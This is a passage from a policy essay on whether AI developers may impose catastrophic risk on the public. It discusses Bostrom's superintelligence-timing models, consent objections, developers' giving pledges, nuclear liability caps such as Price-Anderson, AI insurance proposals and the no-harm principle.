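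### The slowdown calls of 2026

Amodei's September essay called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. He also wanted the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably.

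In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passages quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

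The delay is better evidence than the essays, because Anthropic gave something up by delaying. It shows that a leading lab can choose to wait several weeks, so compulsion cannot excuse all of the labs' speed. It does not show that a lab could stop for years without others overtaking it, and Anthropic had more room than most, since Karpf describes it as winning the race. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to set its own pace at all. Labs risk little by supporting a slowdown in public, and they would show more by accepting a binding limit.

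These events also bear on Tan's prediction that a limited disaster will not slow the race because it changes only people's estimate of *D*. Downes says OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face motivated Amodei's September essay. If so, a fairly harmless incident helped persuade the head of a leading lab to ask for a slower race. But Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, so the break-in may have affected what he said more than what Anthropic did.

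Amodei does not claim that Anthropic has no choice. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but only "infeasible" suggests compulsion. He also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That implies Anthropic could stop and is continuing because it thinks it should. His reasons for continuing are the benefits of AI, the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first, and his belief that the right choices can make the risk very small.

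In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) disputes the last of these. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. On this view, rivalry might eventually leave a country with no good alternative to building AGI, but the country could not use that as an excuse until it had seriously tried to end the race.

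## Shared benefits as payment for shared danger

Developers who have no excuse for imposing a one-sided risk can still try to justify it by its benefits to the people exposed. Hansson thinks such a risk can be fair if it is part of an arrangement that benefits each of those people. AGI might produce cures and wealth that nearly everyone would want, but it is less clear how much danger those benefits could outweigh, or whether everyone in danger would receive them.

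In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the benefits of superintelligence could outweigh a great deal of risk. He compares building it to heart surgery, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe coronary disease might die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Everyone is in a similar position, he argues, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of us within decades, and superintelligence might cure both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

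About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 82 million in 16 months. A 1% risk of extinction has the same expected death toll. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those everyday deaths, a two-year delay that removed a 1% extinction risk would lead to more expected deaths than it prevented.

### The life-expectancy model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If new medicine kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

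Now suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. People then have a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 more years and otherwise get nothing. Launching increases their life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

1 − *x* > 40/1,400 ≈ 2.9%

*x* < 97.1%.

At a 97% risk of death, for example, people have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. That averages 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now.

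This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

The model also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone therefore counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second deal. Nobody gains from other people's deaths in the first, but it would probably end humanity, while the second would leave about 250 million survivors. The model shows when a gamble raises average life expectancy, but that doesn't establish when somebody may take it on everyone's behalf.

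### What the later models change

Developers could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but about 2.5% of people die of other causes each year in Bostrom's model. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, this means waiting 9.4 years. Starting from 20%, it means waiting eight months, and from 5%, launching immediately. If research halved the risk every year, the launch point would drop to 3.4%.

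Even in a model that allows for waiting, launching can be the better choice despite a nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because the gain of 1,400 years is so large.

Bostrom then reduces the prize in two ways. One is to give less weight to years in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40-year life is worth 18.2 years in present terms and the 1,400-year life only 32.6, so the break-even risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to

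1 − 18.2/32.6 ≈ 44%.

The other is to assume that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once, though in the simplest model that is a fair bet. Both changes generally lengthen the best delay. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

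In a more elaborate model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished AGI to study. Bostrom suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests to the model, so that developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The plan relies on developers being able to stop when the race is most competitive. Bostrom acknowledges that the leaders are only months apart, and suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily.

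He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much more to a long government ban than to a single company delaying its own launch.

Bostrom does not present this as a complete case for building superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he recommends not fixating on the numbers. He also calls it "plausible" there that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the working paper he calls it "clear". "Plausible" seems the better word, because the result depends so much on medicine that doesn't exist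 yet.

### Whether humanity is like a patient

A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling adult would wrong them even if the odds of success were excellent. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", although a few companies would in effect be operating on eight billion people at once by developing AGI. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

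Bostrom's defenders could reply that a ban also affects people without their consent. A 75-year-old with cancer might see superintelligence as their only hope, and a government that stopped others from building it would take that hope away. This is a real drawback of a ban. But nobody caused the cancer, whereas developers would be creating the danger to everyone else. We don't usually think a patient's need for a cure entitles a doctor to risk the neighbours' lives.

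People of different ages would also accept different levels of risk. In the simplest model the difference hardly matters, because 1,400 years is far longer than anyone has left. An 80-year-old who expects ten more years breaks even at a 99.3% risk, and a 20-year-old who expects 60 breaks even at 95.7%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the figures would be 66.7% and 25%. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and adds that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore favor one too. Patients can have their operations on different days, but everyone would share a single launch, and many people would think it came at the wrong time.

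The benefits may depend on where people live as well. Bostrom mentions that the leading country's citizens might gain more than others, but leaves the matter out of his analysis. Suppose a launch carries a 30% risk. People in a rich country are certain to get the new treatments if it succeeds, so they can expect 0.7 × 1,400 = 980 years. People in a poor country have only a 1% chance of getting them, and otherwise live as long as they would have anyway. They can expect

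0.7 × (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40) ≈ 37.5 years,

which is less than the 40 they had before. One group gains 940 years and the other loses two and a half. Average life expectancy could still rise enormously, but the second group would be net losers, and Hansson would say that the launch violates their rights.

Many people also care about more than how long they live. Häggström thinks that if we asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question bizarre, and few would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, but plenty of people would probably turn down a gamble that raised their life expectancy, because they want their children to grow up or humanity to continue. If Bostrom's supporters replied that these people misunderstand their own interests, Häggström would call that paternalism, and he is unwilling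 to accept paternalism that probably kills everyone.

Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry it for their parents' sake. That may be right for families, but no opposing wish cancels out the wish that humanity should survive.

These objections to Bostrom's argument weaken as the risk falls. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 1% chance of immediate death loses 0.4 years of life expectancy, so they would break even if a successful launch added five months to their life. Advanced medicine could plausibly do that for most people, provided it reached them.

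### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the broadest promise in its 2018 charter, which commits it to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is supposed to help do this. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion and that the foundation now had a path to "major resources before AGI arrives". At the end of that year the stake was worth $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares.

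The foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its 2025 grants came to $41 million, or half a cent for each person alive. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants, which *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) describes as partly a response to the jobs AI may destroy. By December it had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

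The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). This broad mission leaves its directors free to decide who gets what, and when. American state attorneys general can hold a charity to its stated purpose, but a farmer in Kenya could not sue for a share of the benefits. The directors also control the company whose growth makes the foundation richer, which gives them a stake in the risk they are meant to compensate people for.

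The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would be easier to enforce. AI companies would sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity. They would sign early, while no company could be sure it would be the one to pay. One suggested trigger was annual profit above 1% of the world's economic output, a threshold that is now more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, before costs, was $16.3 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A court could enforce the contract, but no company would owe anything until it was more profitable than any in history.

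Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November share sale. But the company's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that they are not legally binding, that the founders have not settled the recipients or the timing, and that the founders may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year. Sataua calculates that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

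Anthropic has separately set aside 5% of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund might support charities or pay "specific populations" directly. Canelakes valued the stake at about $74 billion in late November and found no timetable for spending it. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so outsiders have no claim on it. Employees have also pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

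A public wealth fund could give people a legal right to be paid. A government would hold shares in AI companies and pay its citizens a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised the idea since 2025, and *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the companies' own plans for sharing profits. If a legislature wrote the dividend into law, citizens could claim it in court unless a later legislature repealed it. But foreigners would usually get nothing, and an American fund would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to the risk. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America", which would also leave out people in other countries.

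### The price of a 1% risk

Nobody can compensate people for extinction after it happens. Compensating the survivors of an existential catastrophe would be little easier, because if a company had lost control of the world to its AI system, courts might no longer function and the company's shares might be worthless.

After a smaller disaster, such as one that killed a million people, the victims' relatives could at least receive money. But none of these pledges reserves any for them, and a developer's shares would probably collapse just when the families needed the money.

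The alternative is to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose building AGI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at $100,000, a hundredth of the $10 million in the earlier example of the neighbour's dam. The world's 8.2 billion people would be owed

0.01 × 8,200,000,000 × $100,000 = $8.2 trillion,

or $1,000 each. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, the largest single fund, comes to about $20 each, which is 2% of that. Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges, the company's match and the founders' pledges are together worth about $248 billion at the November offering price. Adding them all would bring the total to about $51 each, or 5%.

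Even at the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, compensation would cost $3.1 trillion. The foundation's whole stake would cover a risk of only about 1 in 5,000. These figures value a life at $100,000, which is very low. At $10 million per life, compensation for a 1% risk would cost $820 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

Developers could spend less on compensation by paying poor people less, since someone who earns $1,000 a year might accept a smaller sum than someone who earns $100,000. Economists often value risks by what people would pay to avoid them, which also produces lower values for poorer people. But both people would face the same chance of death, and it seems unfair to treat the poorer person's life as worth less because they have less money.

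People would also need to be paid before serious risks begin, and early enough to spend the money. Those risks can begin while a company is still using a model internally, and several people who build AI think the danger could arrive within a few years. Most of Anthropic's founders' shares may be locked up until November 2027, and many of its employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until the spring.

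Shares are a poor way to pay people for bearing the danger of AGI, because they are worth most if AGI succeeds and nothing if it kills everyone. A developer could avoid this problem by selling the shares and handing out cash, but selling hundreds of billions of dollars' worth quickly would probably lower their price.

Longer life could compensate people far more than any of these funds. On Bostrom's assumptions, five extra months of life per person would make up for a 1% risk, which sounds more achievable than giving away $8.2 trillion. Yet none of these pledges gives anyone a right to treatment. The OpenAI Foundation is funding disease research, which may well help people, but that funding doesn't guarantee that a patient in a poor country will get the resulting drug.

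### Sharing success and winning consent

These pledges make more sense as a way of dividing the profits if AGI goes well. Amodei explained the founders' pledge by his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and much of the other giving is meant for workers who lose their jobs. The delay in payment doesn't matter here, because people would be alive to receive the money. The sums are also large by the standards of charity. Canelakes cites a total of $617 billion for all American giving in 2025.

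Dividing the profits from AGI fairly would not answer people who object to the risk. If a man bets his neighbour's house at a casino and wins, giving the neighbour half the winnings is better than keeping them all, and the neighbour may be glad of the money. But the man still had no right to bet the house, and a promise to share the winnings would have been worthless if he had lost.

A pledge might do more if it persuaded people to accept the risk beforehand. A town can agree to have a chemical plant nearby in return for lower taxes and a new school because its residents know the terms and can vote against them. For AGI, the terms would have to cover everyone, and people would need some way to refuse. The existing pledges are revocable and specify no date or recipients, so someone deciding whether to accept a 1% chance of death can't give them much weight.

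A clearer offer might give every person on Earth free access to any life-extending treatment and a fixed share of the profits, under enforceable contracts. If a solid majority of the world's people accepted it, the offer would meet Häggström's demand for consent and come much closer to benefiting each person, as Hansson requires.

Even then, poor and seriously ill people might accept mainly because they had so little to lose. Bostrom treats their situation as a reason to hurry. But rich countries could relieve a lot of poverty and disease without AGI, and it would be troubling if their failure to do so made the gamble attractive. People who voted against the offer would be entitled to the same treatments and money as everyone else, but they could object that they were risking their lives for benefits they had turned down.

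## Nuclear power's liability caps and state backing

None of the AI companies' pledges sets aside money for the victims of a disaster. A government can require an industry to do so, as the United States has with nuclear power, but Congress also capped how much the industry would have to pay. This makes nuclear power the clearest case of a state knowingly shifting a one-sided risk onto the public. The risk is one-sided because people who live near a reactor don't endanger it to a comparable degree.

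Congress had some idea of the danger when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that year that a worst-case accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people immediately, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant, and companies would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. The act therefore promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the insurance. Nobody had to pay victims more than the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the commission's worst case.

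### How the layers work

Today the industry provides nearly all the money, in two layers that the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes. The operator of each large nuclear plant must first buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. They may also have to pay a 5% surcharge, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total for one accident is

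$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The owners owe nothing beyond this cap. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

In return, reactor owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims have to show that the accident harmed them, but not that anybody was careless. They can't make up a shortfall from their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

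Money from the second layer could also arrive slowly. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Title 10* caps owners' payments for an accident at $24.7 million per reactor per year. The whole pool would therefore provide about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay in full.

No accident has yet required the second layer. The most expensive so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. This is good evidence that the scheme can deal quickly with a small accident.

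### An accident above the cap

Suppose an accident at one American reactor does $90 billion of damage to the public, roughly the Congressional Research Service's figure for the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Insurers pay the first $0.5 billion and reactor owners the next $15.8 billion. No one has a duty to pay the remaining $73.7 billion, which is more than four-fifths of the damage.

If a court divided the fund in proportion to losses, each victim would get about 18% of what they lost. A family that had to abandon a $400,000 house would receive about $72,000. If Congress chose to pay the rest, it would cost a little over $200 per American.

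The company responsible would pay very little of this. If it owned two reactors, it would owe the pool $332 million, or less than 0.4% of the damage, the same amount as a company with two reactors on the other side of the country. The company responsible would also lose its reactor, though it must carry separate insurance for cleaning up the site.

The Fukushima accident involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would contribute once for each reactor that released radiation. Victims would then receive 53 percent of their losses.

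Sharing the cost equally among reactor owners fits Fletcher's test fairly well, since each owner exposes the others to a similar bill. The shortfall does not fit the test. Fletcher allowed for taxpayers to compensate the victims of a useful but dangerous business, so he could accept a public payment of $73.7 billion, but not leaving that loss with the people whose homes were contaminated.

### The challenge in *Duke Power*

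In 1973, 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas joined an environmental group and a labour organisation to challenge the cap. A federal district court ruled it unconstitutional. The judge found that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that it encouraged carelessness, and that victims got nothing in return for losing their right to sue for more. The judge also objected that "an arbitrarily chosen segment of society", the victims of an accident, would bear the cost of a technology that benefits everyone. This resembles a complaint about nonreciprocal risk, although the judge was comparing benefits with burdens, not the risks that each side imposed.

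The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, for which Congress needed only a rational purpose, and he accepted encouraging private companies to build reactors as one. He conceded that any figure for the cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought an accident causing damage above it was extremely unlikely. Congress had also promised to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" if one happened.

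The majority thought the public had received enough in exchange for the cap. The Act gave victims a guaranteed fund and spared them from having to prove fault, whereas without it they might have spent years suing a utility that soon ran out of money. The residents replied that courts would probably have held reactor owners strictly liable anyway, so giving up the defences gave victims nothing extra. They may have been right, but the guaranteed money was the more valuable part of the exchange, because strict liability is worth little against a bankrupt company.

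The Court's point about probability is less convincing as a defence of the cap's fairness. If accidents with damages above the cap are extremely unlikely, the government could promise everyone full compensation at very little expected cost. A promise to consider compensation after an accident costs even less, but a family deciding whether to live near a reactor can't rely on it.

To decide whether the residents could sue, the justices also had to consider what would happen without the cap. They accepted the district court's finding of a "substantial likelihood" that the company could not complete and run the plants without it. This finding also matters morally. If the plants depended on the cap, Congress helped create the danger as well as divide the losses from it, and so shares responsibility for imposing it.

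Burger rejected the charge that the cap encouraged carelessness, partly because the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. That incentive is too weak, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Burger also replied, more convincingly, that the cap left the government's licensing process as strict as before, so regulators could still refuse to approve an unsafe plant.

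### Who paid after Fukushima

Many European countries also cap liability, under the Paris Convention. Since January 2022 its members have had to make nuclear operators liable for at least €700 million, whether or not the operators were at fault, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* describes a supplementary convention, signed in Brussels, under which the state where the plant stands pays for damage between €700 million and €1.2 billion, and the member states together pay for damage above that, up to €1.5 billion. Countries may provide more than these minimum amounts, but €1.5 billion would cover only about 2% of the damage from an accident like Fukushima.

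Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, so the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owed compensation for all the damage from Fukushima. It could not have paid this alone. By July 2026 it had received ¥188.9 billion from an indemnity contract under Japanese law and ¥11.5 trillion from a state-backed fund, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The indemnity contract, which existed before the accident, provided less than 2% of this money.

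The government borrows to provide this money and pays the interest, while power companies gradually repay the principal. Nikkei Asian Review's *Who will pay for decommissioning the Fukushima reactors?* (2016) reports that 11 nuclear operators, including TEPCO, contributed ¥163 billion in the year to March 2016, and that TEPCO added ¥70 billion. The 11 companies' contributions were supposed to build up a reserve for future accidents but were going towards Fukushima claims. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to repay ¥7.9 trillion, the government's 2016 estimate for compensation alone.

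According to CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the government also expected to spend ¥4 trillion on decontamination and ¥1.6 trillion of public money on storing contaminated soil. It hoped to recover the decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares. If the shares sell for too little, taxpayers may have to cover more of those costs.

The 2016 estimate, including the cost of dismantling the reactors, was ¥21.5 trillion, nearly double the previous one. Enerdata reports that TEPCO was to pay ¥15.9 trillion of this, other major utilities ¥3.7 trillion and newer power companies ¥0.24 trillion, with customers paying part of TEPCO's share through higher electricity prices.

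TEPCO therefore did not pay for everything despite its unlimited liability, but victims' claims were not capped. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows payments of about ¥11.6 trillion by April 2025. Much of the cost has moved to people who used the electricity, which is close to what Cai's principle of fair risk sharing requires. This fits Fletcher's test less well, because customers and rival companies did not run the reactors that failed.

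### Subsidy or public bargain

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the danger they create. Supporters reply that the Act provides an assured source of compensation, while victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all.

The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose the only accident that could exceed the cap is the one above, with $73.7 billion of damage beyond the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 1 million chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth about $74,000 a year per reactor. Someone who notes that Chernobyl and Fukushima happened within 25 years of each other might put the chance at 1 in 10,000, which would make the cap worth $7.4 million a year per reactor. For the country's 94 operating reactors, the subsidy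 would total about $7 million a year at the lower probability and about $690 million at the higher one.

The estimated subsidy also depends on whether economists compare the cap with full payment of damages or with ordinary bankruptcy. A company with only $20 billion could never pay $90 billion in damages, so the cap saves it less than $20 billion. The rest of the loss would fall on victims or taxpayers even without a cap. Comparing the cap with full payment therefore gives a much larger estimate. Insurers also charge extra for risks they can't estimate well, so the market price of unlimited cover, if anyone sold it, would be higher than the expected loss.

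The low estimate is hard to reconcile with the industry's view that it could not build new reactors without the cap. A company would be unlikely to abandon a reactor over an expected saving of only $74,000 a year. Perhaps the owners think a large accident is more likely than the estimate assumes, or they will not accept even a tiny chance of bankruptcy.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the scheme has earned the US government modest revenue. The scheme may still be a subsidy, because an insurer can collect premiums for decades before the first large claim.

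Both sides are partly right, because Price-Anderson limits what the industry pays and also what victims are guaranteed. The first limit may be necessary to get private companies to build reactors, but the second is harder to justify. Congress could keep the first and promise public money for all the remaining damage. Victims would then have the guaranteed fund and full compensation without having to prove fault. Taxpayers would bear the cost of encouraging nuclear power, much of which now falls on the people near an accident.

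### Insuring AI developers

Several legal scholars and AI researchers want to adapt these arrangements to AI. Henson would combine strict liability with two layers of insurance, so that developers pay for harm but have some protection from ruinous claims. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024) sets out a similar plan in more detail. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers alone would be liable for these events, even without proof of fault, but their liability would be capped. They would also have to buy insurance.

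Trout's best argument for the cap is that bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover. If a developer has $50 billion and its model does $1 trillion of damage, victims can get at most $50 billion. With a cap of $200 billion and enough insurance to meet it, they would get four times as much, although $800 billion of losses would still fall on them or on taxpayers. Compulsory insurance would also make developers pay in advance for a danger they might underestimate, and Trout thinks the most successful developers may underestimate it most.

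A second, weaker argument is Trout's suggestion that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers less active but not more careful. People exposed to the danger without choosing it may need developers to be less active. If developers would stop training the most dangerous models rather than accept liability for them, a cap puts people at greater risk, as the cap on nuclear liability did in the Carolinas.

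Insurers might make AI safer by inspecting developers and charging the careless ones more. Nuclear power offers some evidence for this. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, adjusts its premiums after inspecting plants, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that its ratings correlate with the regulator's findings. But the pool's liability ends at $500 million, so it pays the same whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. Insurers of AI would likewise have no direct financial reason to prevent damage above their own limits.

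*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for risks too large for private insurance. Developers would pay it a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. If a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee would be $1 billion, and halving the risk would save the developer $500 million. Nuclear operators had no such incentive. The government used to calculate their indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so a badly run plant paid the same as a well-run one of equal size.

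Estimating the risk would be the hard part. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, people maximise this reward by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so Trout would have independent experts outnumber them and might exclude a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The method has had few tests. It also measures only what experts believe, so if they all underestimate the danger, the fee will be too low.

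The fees could pay for safety research, with the government adding money to projects that several developers support. This might reduce the risk for everyone, but it would not compensate bystanders for bearing it, and money spent on research would not be available to victims.

### Bills that would limit liability

Some American legislators have proposed protecting AI developers without creating a fund. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims over mistakes their systems make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. If a doctor harmed a patient by following an AI system's bad advice, the patient could still sue the doctor, but might get nothing if the doctor had taken reasonable care.

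The original version of SB 813, a Californian bill from the same year, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Certification might prevent some accidents, but when it failed to, the victims would bear losses they might otherwise have recovered from the developer.

Both bills would move risk away from developers, as Price-Anderson does for reactor owners. But neither guarantees victims compensation without proof of fault, the feature of Price-Anderson that the Supreme Court relied on in *Duke Power*. That makes the bills harder to defend as a bargain with the public.

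### Where the comparison fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, since both can do more damage than a company could pay for. The comparison is useful for disasters that leave courts, insurers and most of the economy intact, though even then there are important differences.

A company cannot run a reactor in the United States without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval, and Burger relied on this when he denied that the cap encouraged carelessness. Ramakrishnan describes the regulation of AI models before release as "anemic", and argues that AI needs strong regulation in advance because liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A cap on AI liability would weaken developers' financial incentive to be careful, with no licensing system to replace it.

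A reactor also stays in one place, so officials can plan evacuations and residents know they live near it. Residents can also object before construction, as those in the Carolinas did. A stolen or downloaded AI model can run anywhere, so its potential victims have no equivalent warning. It is also easier to identify a release of radiation than to decide what counts as an "AI incident", a difficulty that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises for insurance.

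The nuclear pool works because, after an accident at one reactor, dozens of others can still earn the money to compensate victims. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI. After a serious disaster, investors might abandon all of them, or governments might shut them down, just when victims needed to be paid. A state guarantee would help, provided the state survived with enough money.

The worst nuclear accidents are regional, and even after Fukushima the rest of Japan could pay the victims. Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate victims after an existential catastrophe, so for that risk the proposed fee would be a tax on danger rather than insurance. Even at $100,000 per life, the fee for a 1% risk of extinction would be $8.2 trillion, the same amount needed to compensate everyone in advance for the risk. No developer could pay that, so charging it would amount to a ban.

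## Risk across borders and the no-harm principle

When Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability, most of the people who stood to lose were Americans, who could at least vote for a different Congress. Most people exposed to the risk from AGI have no such vote. The leading developers are American, and only Americans, about 4% of humanity, can vote out the government that oversees them. Their closest rivals, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. About 340 million people live in the United States and 1.4 billion in China, so nearly four in five of the world's 8.2 billion people live in neither country.

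Under the no-harm principle in international law, a state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states. Arbitrators and judges developed the principle in disputes over fumes, naval mines and rivers, but it's uncertain how well it fits AI.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

The no-harm principle goes back to the *Trail smelter case* (1941). A lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, released sulphur dioxide that drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932. The two governments then asked three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, to deal with the damage from 1932 onward.

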